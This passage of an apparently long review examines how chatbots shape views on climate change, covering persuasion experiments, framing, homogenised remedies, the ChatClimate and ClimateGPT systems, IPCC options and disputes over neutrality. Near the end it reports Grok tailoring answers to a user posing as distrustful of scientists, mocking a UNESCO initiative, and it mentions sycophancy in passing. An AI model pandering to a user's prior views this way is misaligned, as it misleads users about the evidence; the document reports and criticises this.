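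The comparison groups also differed. Hornsey and colleagues compared the conversation with reading a press release about a climate science report, while Czarnek and colleagues' main comparison was a chat about an unrelated topic. A press release also informs people, so the conversation would have a smaller advantage over it than over an unrelated chat.

Another possible explanation is that the participants differed. Many of Czarnek and colleagues' participants were not sceptics in the usual sense, since people who feel overwhelmed by climate change believe in it. But the conversations worked about equally well whatever people had believed beforehand, which counts against this explanation, at least for the immediate effect. The difference between a specific objection and a general outlook seems to me the most plausible of these explanations, but testing it would require measuring both in the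 same people over the same period.

### Answers to ordinary questions

Users usually ask a chatbot questions, and it answers without any instruction to persuade them. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) studied a similar situation in *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*. Between December 2021 and February 2022, 3,290 people talked with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. They led the conversations, which lasted six to twelve rounds.

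The researchers compared the quarter of participants who accepted climate science least with everyone else. This quarter moved 0.2 points further towards accepting human-caused climate change on a five-point scale, but their satisfaction with the conversation was 0.42 points lower and their wish to continue it was 0.61 points lower. Outside a paid study, many of them might have stopped before the chatbot could influence them.

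The 0.2 points may not all come from the conversation, because the study had no group that answered the questions twice without a chat. People who score lowest on a questionnaire usually score a little higher the next time, since some of them were low partly by chance. The expected narrowing of the gap is

narrowing = (1 − reliability) × initial gap

The study's attitude questions had a reliability of about 0.87. If the sceptical quarter of participants started 1.5 points below the others, regression to the mean alone would shrink the gap by 0.13 × 1.5, or about 0.2 points. The effect could be smaller, because people remember what they answered a few minutes earlier. The other participants also became slightly more supportive, which regression to the mean would not produce, so the conversations probably had some influence. The study did not follow up with participants later.

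Remshard and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate. One group discussed climate actions with a chatbot that had emissions data and instructions to personalise its advice. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much each cuts emissions and said how willing they were to take them.

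| Group | Error in ranking (lower is better) | Willingness to take high-impact actions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The ordinary chatbot made almost no difference to how well people ranked the actions. The specialised one improved their rankings by 0.23 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, but its advantage over web search was not statistically significant. Even the people who used it ranked the actions poorly. A random order would score about 4.6 if the error is the average number of places by which people misplaced an action.

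People did not become more willing to act because they ranked the actions better, so the chatbot seems to have motivated them in some other way. It did not change support for climate policies, which was about 85 out of 100 in every group. Talking about personal choices apparently affected only views of personal choices. The researchers measured all of this straight after the task, and they measured intentions, which people often don't carry out.

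Whether people believe a chatbot's answer also depends on their prior views. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check climate claims and rated how credible the claims and the answers were. People who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were already familiar with ChatGPT or were younger gave higher credibility ratings. Once the analysis controlled for these differences, answers with a positive tone and richer content also got higher ratings, and answers that cited authorities were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes. These are correlations, so they don't show that the answers changed anyone's mind.

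Wang's result suggests that people who already worry about the climate would be the most likely to accept a slanted answer. They have little reason to dispute an answer that matches their view of the science.

### The experiment that would test framing

None of these experiments varied whom an answer blames, which country it concentrates on or what kind of remedy it proposes. Schäfer and colleagues describe the effects of AI on framing as an open question. The studies closest to this question changed a text's tone but not whom it blames. In one study cited by Schäfer and colleagues, news summaries rewritten with GPT to stress fear and hope increased people's intentions to protect the environment. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used AI to reword headlines so that sceptics would expect to disagree with them less. Sceptics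 engaged more with the new headlines, and their beliefs moved modestly towards the consensus, according to Schäfer and colleagues.

The persuasion experiments are a poor guide here because they tried to change beliefs that people had held for years. Most people have probably never decided whether banks share the blame for deforestation. A short chatbot answer could have more influence on an opinion that is barely formed, though the next source might also change that opinion more easily.

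A direct test could start from the two deforestation answers in the first section, one about farming and the other about foreign demand. Researchers would write eight versions, one for each combination of culprit (growers or buyers), setting (the forest country or the importing country) and remedy (better enforcement or a change in how trade works). Every sentence would have to be true, and all eight versions would need the same length and tone. They should also differ only as much as real chatbot answers do, since a larger contrast would overstate the effect.

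Participants would ask the question in their own words, and a chatbot would follow hidden instructions to give one of the eight answers. A ninth group would read about an unrelated topic. Everyone would then say in their own words who is responsible, because a list of options would remind them of culprits the answer had omitted. After that, they could divide 100 points of responsibility among growers, traders, banks, governments and consumers, and say which policies they support. Running the study in both Brazil and Belgium would show whether people accept blame as readily as they assign it.

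Each comparison would use all the participants who received an answer, half on each side. The number needed on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, is roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 would therefore take 1,600 people in each group, or 3,200 in total. If only 36% of the effect remained after a month, detecting it would take about 25,000 people in total. Studies that large are expensive, which may be one reason researchers know so little about lasting effects.

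Reading one answer is also different from reading similar answers for months. To study the longer exposure, researchers could recruit volunteers who use a chatbot regularly and, with their consent, add one of two standing instructions to it for three months. At the end, they would have to explain the slant in the answers to participants.

### Similar answers and public debate

Chatbots could narrow public debate by giving millions of people much the same answer. Newspapers are slanted too, but in different directions, and their readers argue with one another. Post-training may reduce the range of remedies a model suggests, and models from different developers often give the same advice on everyday dilemmas.

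A simple measure of how much opinion has narrowed is the chance that two people picked at random favour the same remedy, which is the sum of the squares of the remedies' shares. If ten remedies each have 10% support, that chance is 10%. Now suppose 30% of people, drawn evenly from all ten groups, adopt whatever a chatbot recommends. If every chatbot recommends the same remedy, its share rises to 37%, the others fall to 7%, and the chance rises to 18%. If those people instead divide equally among five chatbots that each recommend a different remedy, the chance rises only to 11%. In this example, the similarity of the chatbots therefore matters more than the number of people who follow them.

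This kind of narrowing can happen even if every user benefits. Someone who had never thought about remedies and learns about heat pumps from a chatbot knows more than before. But if everyone learns about the same remedy, the public as a whole may discuss fewer ideas.

There is little evidence that chatbots are making people's views on climate change more alike. During Chen and colleagues' conversations, the share of participants' replies that supported the climate and Black Lives Matter positions rose from 20% to 25%, bringing them closer to GPT-3's responses. Such convergence is a gain on whether people cause climate change, because that question has a right answer, but it could be a loss on whether to tax carbon or restrict trade. The experiment did not measure which remedies people favoured or whether their views became more alike.

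The case for chatbots depends on what people would otherwise read. The difference may be small for people who would otherwise search the web. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that chatbots and web searches raised political knowledge about equally. Chatbots may matter more for people who would otherwise read nothing. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people found AI-driven climate communication more engaging than text, especially if they had not been very curious about the climate. In Chen and colleagues' study, people without a university degree moved 0.07 points further towards accepting climate science than graduates did, a tiny difference but in a helpful direction.

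On settled facts, chatbot answers probably help people's understanding more than they harm it. The best models answer most textbook questions correctly, and it does no harm if millions of people learn the same correct figure for sea-level rise. There is more reason to worry about questions of blame and remedies, where a user sees only some of the many defensible answers and may take them for the whole range.

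The benefit is also smallest for some of the people who need it most. A Swahili speaker in a rural district may have few newspapers, websites or local experts to consult about the climate where she lives, so a chatbot could add a great deal to what she knows. But its answers to her are more likely to be wrong or vague, and she has fewer ways to check them.

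## Ways of correcting the answers, and who decides what is neutral

That user would probably get better answers from models trained on more text in Swahili and more text about places like her district. Global Issues reports that UNESCO and UCL want technology companies to invest more in local datasets and multilingual development. Developers can also change post-training, make a chatbot look things up in chosen documents, or build a specialised climate model. Users can ask better questions. None of these corrects every kind of bias.

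### Changing what a model learns

Training on more local text should reduce factual errors and vague answers about particular places, but it would not stop a model from giving in when a user objects. In 2023, Mullappilly and colleagues adapted a small model to answer climate questions in Arabic, using training examples generated by ChatGPT. The January 2024 paper on ClimateGPT, a family of language models for climate topics, tested in English how much the choice of training text matters.

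They trained one model from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of text that they had chosen themselves. They also took Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it further on 4.2 billion tokens about the climate. The two models were the same size, but the one whose training text they fully controlled did much worse on climate tests, averaging 46.2 compared with 77.1 for the other.

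Choosing the text also involved political decisions, whether or not the developers saw them that way. According to *ClimateGPT*, they kept only documents that a program rated as very probably English, and they filtered out sources on politics to limit opinion pieces. The politics filter would have removed some climate denial, but probably also arguments about who should pay for climate damage.

Translating questions into English can narrow the language gap for models that are weak in the original language, without new training text. The ClimateGPT team gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 school exam questions in Arabic, and it got 25% right, about what guessing would achieve with four options. It got 38% right when the team translated the questions into English. Jais, a model trained in both languages, got 40.9% right in Arabic and 36% after translation.

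Post-training is a better place to tackle sycophancy, false balance and a narrow range of remedies, though it can't supply facts that a model never learned. Developers could, for example, recruit raters from more countries. Suppose 90% of raters live in countries that import beef and soy, and 80% of them prefer the "farming" answer about deforestation from the first section. In the forest countries, 80% prefer the "demand" answer. The share of all raters who favour the "farming" answer is then

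0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

With equal numbers from both groups, it would be 50%, and the ratings would no longer shift the model toward either group. The model would still keep any slant from its training text. Somebody would also have to decide whether equal numbers were fair, since the importing countries might have more people and the forest countries might have more at stake.

### ChatClimate

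Retrieval lets developers choose the documents behind an answer without retraining the model. Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *chatClimate*, describe a chatbot that combines GPT-4 with the IPCC's latest full set of reports. It works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the reports into short passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the program turns that into a vector too.
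3. It compares the question with the passages and picks the five closest.
4. GPT-4 receives the question and the five passages, with instructions to cite the report and page.

The program measures closeness by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results:

similarity = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *qₙpₙ*

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the question's vector was (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 and one at (1, 0) would score 0.8, so the program would rank the first passage higher. The score measures similarity of meaning, not whether a passage is correct, current or fair.

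The researchers asked three versions of the chatbot 13 questions. One was GPT-4 alone, another could use only the IPCC passages, and a hybrid could also add GPT-4's own knowledge if it labelled what it added. IPCC authors on the team scored the answers from 1 to 5 and found the hybrid the most accurate overall. When asked whether it was still possible to limit warming to 1.5 °C, GPT-4 alone scored 3 and the other two scored 5. When asked when the world would reach 1.5 °C, GPT-4 alone scored 2, the IPCC-only version 4 and the hybrid 5.

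The second set of scores is odd, because all three versions gave the same range, 2030 to 2052. The graders must have rewarded something else as well, perhaps the page references. The range was also out of date, since the retrieved passage was summarising a special report that the IPCC published in 2018. The newer reports put the central estimate in the early 2030s. The hybrid got full marks for an answer that cited a real page but missed the update. In a May 2023 revision of the paper, Vaghefi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation was not their main focus and that they had not yet described how far the graders agreed.

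Retrieval also changed how the answers dealt with responsibility. On limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the answer from GPT-4 without retrieval called for action from "governments, businesses, and individuals worldwide". The answers from the two versions given IPCC passages were more specific about emissions, and the hybrid's answer included how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 and 2050, but neither answer named anyone who should cut them.

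### ClimateGPT

ClimateGPT combines specialised training with retrieval. Its developers presented a first version at the COP28 climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. After training Llama 2 on climate text, they taught it to answer questions using examples that people had written:

- 74 examples came from interviews with a single expert, an agricultural ecologist at Stanford University.
- 403 came from a small team of early-career climate scientists at European universities.
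- 9,663 came from 99 non-specialists in six countries, who worked mainly from IPCC summaries and official websites such as those of NASA and the European Parliament.

When a user asks a question, the system finds the 60 most relevant pages in its library and picks five short passages from them. It can also repeat the search among passages labelled as natural science, economics or social science, and write a separate answer from each set as well as a general one. This ensures some coverage of the social side of climate change, but drawing on several disciplines doesn't guarantee a range of viewpoints. An economic answer could discuss only carbon prices, and a social one could describe poverty without mentioning who caused it.

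The tests cover only part of this system. The smallest version based on Llama 2 averaged 77.1 on climate tests. Meta's chat version averaged 68.5 at the same size and 77.0 at ten times the size. Most of these tests asked the model to classify texts or choose an answer from a list, so they provide little evidence of how well it explains a contested issue.

Seven climate researchers and students also compared answers to 50 questions, but only from three versions of ClimateGPT, so the comparison doesn't show whether it was better than an ordinary chatbot. The raters preferred the largest version, and found two invented claims in its answers compared with five in those of the version trained from scratch. They had also written the expert training examples, so they may have favoured answers that resembled their own.

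The developers had the impression that retrieval reduced invented claims but did not test this systematically. In a separate test, the search step placed the right passage among its top five results for 74% of questions. They removed citations from the training examples because the model sometimes made them up, so its answers are harder for users to check than ChatClimate's.

Both systems use models that developers replaced long ago, and a current chatbot with web search might do better than either. Schäfer and colleagues found little research on how many people use such tools, so even a large improvement might reach few users.

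### What IPCC documents bring with them

A chatbot that answers from selected documents depends on whoever selects them. The next table shows the main library behind ClimateGPT.

| Source | Documents | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC reports | 16 | 51% |
| Papers listed under "Potsdam", presumably from the German climate institute there | 390 | 24% |
| Earth4All, a project that calls for major economic change | 14 | 1% |
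| 73 other open-access sources | 336 | 24% |

The IPCC supplies half of this library and all of ChatClimate's. Its reports are the most thorough reviews of climate research, but they can cover only part of it. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites evidence that the share of climate studies included in IPCC reports fell from 60% in the first assessment to around 15% in the sixth. Some of the drop may reflect stricter selection. He also notes criticism that the panel draws on too narrow a literature and under-represents other systems of knowledge.

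The research itself is thin for many poor countries, as Callaghan and colleagues' map of climate impact studies showed, and a chatbot that relies on IPCC reports can hardly avoid inheriting those gaps. Picking only a few passages could make them worse. Suppose 10% of the relevant passages concern Africa and the program in effect picks at random. The chance that none of five passages concerns Africa is

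(1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 59%

With 15 passages, it would be about 21%. Real retrieval isn't random, and a question that names Kenya should bring up passages about Kenya if there are any. The problem is greatest for general questions, such as what climate change does to farming. Nobody appears to have counted the countries in answers grounded in IPCC reports, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A chatbot restricted to the panel's reports also inherits the panel's priorities. The reports don't settle who should pay, so the chatbot should reply that it lacks the information. That is more honest than guessing, but it doesn't show the user the range of answers people have proposed.

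### The IPCC's options

The IPCC hasn't decided how far to involve itself in chatbots. In 2026, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*, set out a range of positions from banning AI in the panel's work to requiring it. They expect the panel to end up somewhere in the middle, with common rules. For communicating its findings, it could:

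- run an official chatbot, which might do no more than find and reproduce paragraphs word for word
- prepare a dataset of its main statements, figures and confidence ratings for developers to train on
- form a partnership with a large developer such as OpenAI or Google
- license tools that use its reports, so that users can tell official ones from the rest.

An official chatbot would give people a stable reference, but it couldn't stop them from pasting IPCC text into other chatbots, which they already do. It could also make mistakes, and two officials who asked it about melting permafrost might get slightly different summaries. Setting the chatbot's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero would make the answers more consistent. But Buck and colleagues point out that consistent answers can still misrepresent the science.

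The dataset looks like the most useful of these options, because it could improve the chatbots people already use. It might also make them less likely to overrate the certainty of IPCC findings, since each statement would come with its rating. But it would not improve answers about places and subjects that the reports cover in little detail.

Filling those gaps is harder. AI could help authors search government and charity reports, as well as studies in more languages, but people would then have to check a lot of material of mixed quality. Including Indigenous knowledge also raises the question of whether the communities concerned have agreed to its use. A strict limit on AI could have drawbacks too. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers who were not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English, so a ban on translation tools would affect them most.

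A comprehensive policy would need the consent of all the panel's member governments. Oil exporters and island states would have an equal say, which would make the policy more legitimate but slower to agree on. Al Khourdajie describes two possible roles for the panel, as a "producer" that develops AI tools itself or as an "assessor" of AI-driven analyses published by others. Governments would probably agree more easily on the assessor role, because reviewing published research is already the panel's job.

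### Asking for several perspectives

Users can change their prompts without waiting for any of this. ChatClimate's first question is an example of where a different prompt might change the answer. Asked only whether limiting warming to 1.5 °C was still possible, GPT-4 replied in 2023 that it was increasingly hard but not impossible. It recommended renewable energy, efficiency and sustainable land use, and described the task as everyone's responsibility.

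A fuller prompt could read, "Is it still possible to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and who should act? Start with the scientific findings. Then explain how people in different regions and with different politics disagree about who should act, and why." The next table gives an invented example of the answer this kind of prompt is meant to produce.

| Part of the answer | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
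| Scientific findings | Warming continues until carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Each year of delay makes it harder to stay within 1.5 °C. |
| A negotiator for an island state | The countries that have emitted most should cut first and pay for the damage. |
| An energy planner in India | Countries with low emissions per person need more time, and cheap loans to replace coal. |
| A European supporter of carbon pricing | A rising price lets companies find the cheapest cuts. |
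| An American conservative | Rapid cuts cost too much, so governments should fund new technology and adaptation. |
| A critic of economic growth | Rich countries should produce and consume less. |

The user now sees that people disagree about who should pay, which GPT-4's answer hid. Putting the findings first helps avoid false balance on the science.

The method has drawbacks. The table shows only one opinion for India, and models tend to caricature the groups they are asked to represent. A 300-word answer would leave about 50 words for each of the six parts, too few to explain the reasons behind each view. The evidence that such requests work is also mixed. Mentioning climate justice improved ChatGPT's stories, but asking GPT-4 to speak for under-represented communities didn't lead it to include colonial history.

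Prompting also helps least the users who don't know that an answer is one-sided, because they have no reason to ask for the other sides. A developer could solve this by adding a similar request to the chatbot's standing instructions for open questions, but the developer would then decide which perspectives to include.

### The dispute over neutrality

Critics such as van der Ven want chatbots to say more about powerful companies, unequal harm and far-reaching change. They can argue that the present answers aren't neutral either, because an answer that never mentions banks protects them from criticism, even if nobody intended it to. On this view, mentioning banks would correct an existing slant.

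Opponents can reply that a slant a company introduces on purpose differs from one that arises from training text. A developer that trained its chatbot to favour economic transformation would be campaigning among hundreds of millions of users who hadn't asked for it. The same methods would also work for a developer that wanted the opposite slant. Grok began hedging on climate change in 2025, which showed how quickly one company's product can shift, whatever xAI had changed.

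Both sides could accept a rule that chatbots should describe the main proposals without endorsing any, but they would disagree about which proposals are the main ones. A developer would include the proposal to end economic growth if it went by academic debate, but not if it went by government policy. Neither choice is neutral, though the chatbot could at least tell the user which one the developer had made.

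Buck and colleagues add a democratic argument for showing the disagreement. An AI tool that presents one assessment as correct can cut short the public debate over policies that makes democratic decisions legitimate. This argument favours answers with more positions, including the view that climate policy already goes too far. Some critics of the chatbots might like such answers less than the ones they have asked for.

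### What governments, the UN and developers say

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, which companies follow voluntarily. Removing a subject from voluntary guidance doesn't forbid developers to correct climate errors, though it does signal that the government won't ask them to. Global Witness overstates the government's position when it describes it as a declaration that the risks of AI misinforming users about climate change "should not be mitigated".

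An executive order from the same month required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples concerned race and gender, not the climate. But the order doesn't define neutrality for a question like "who should pay?", so a cautious company that sells to the government could still consider answers about climate justice a commercial risk and might avoid the subject.

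UNESCO takes nearly the opposite position. Heath reports that its report with UCL warns of AI's "limitations as a trustworthy broker of climate information". The report is part of an international initiative on the integrity of climate information, which UNESCO leads with the UN and Brazil. The lead author, Leona Verdadero, calls for better data and advises people to check facts and to use AI as one source but not the main one. In *New initiative targets AI and reliable climate change information*, Wright (2026) reports on guidance, published during the same conference, that aims to give people everywhere access to credible climate information from AI.

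UNESCO's recommendations mostly concern accuracy, which makes them easier to defend than a demand for particular remedies, but not everyone regards the initiative as neutral. When Global Witness tested chatbots by posing as a user who distrusted scientists, Grok mocked the initiative and defined misinformation as "anything questioning the narrative". Global Witness wants regulators to examine how personalisation affects the information people receive. That would address the difference between the answers its two test users received without requiring regulators to write the answers.

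In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, told them to describe significant views fairly, especially those with reliable evidence behind them. This rule clearly favours the scientific consensus on the causes of warming. Evidence can also inform the question of who should pay, by showing who emitted how much and what each policy would cost, but it can't settle how much past emissions should count. The rule doesn't specify who decides which views are significant, so in practice OpenAI does.

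Published rules let anyone check a company's answers against its own standard. They would be more useful if developers also disclosed how they choose sources, when they change a chatbot's standing instructions and where their raters live. An auditor who noticed a shift like Grok's could then look for its cause in those disclosures instead of asking the chatbot.
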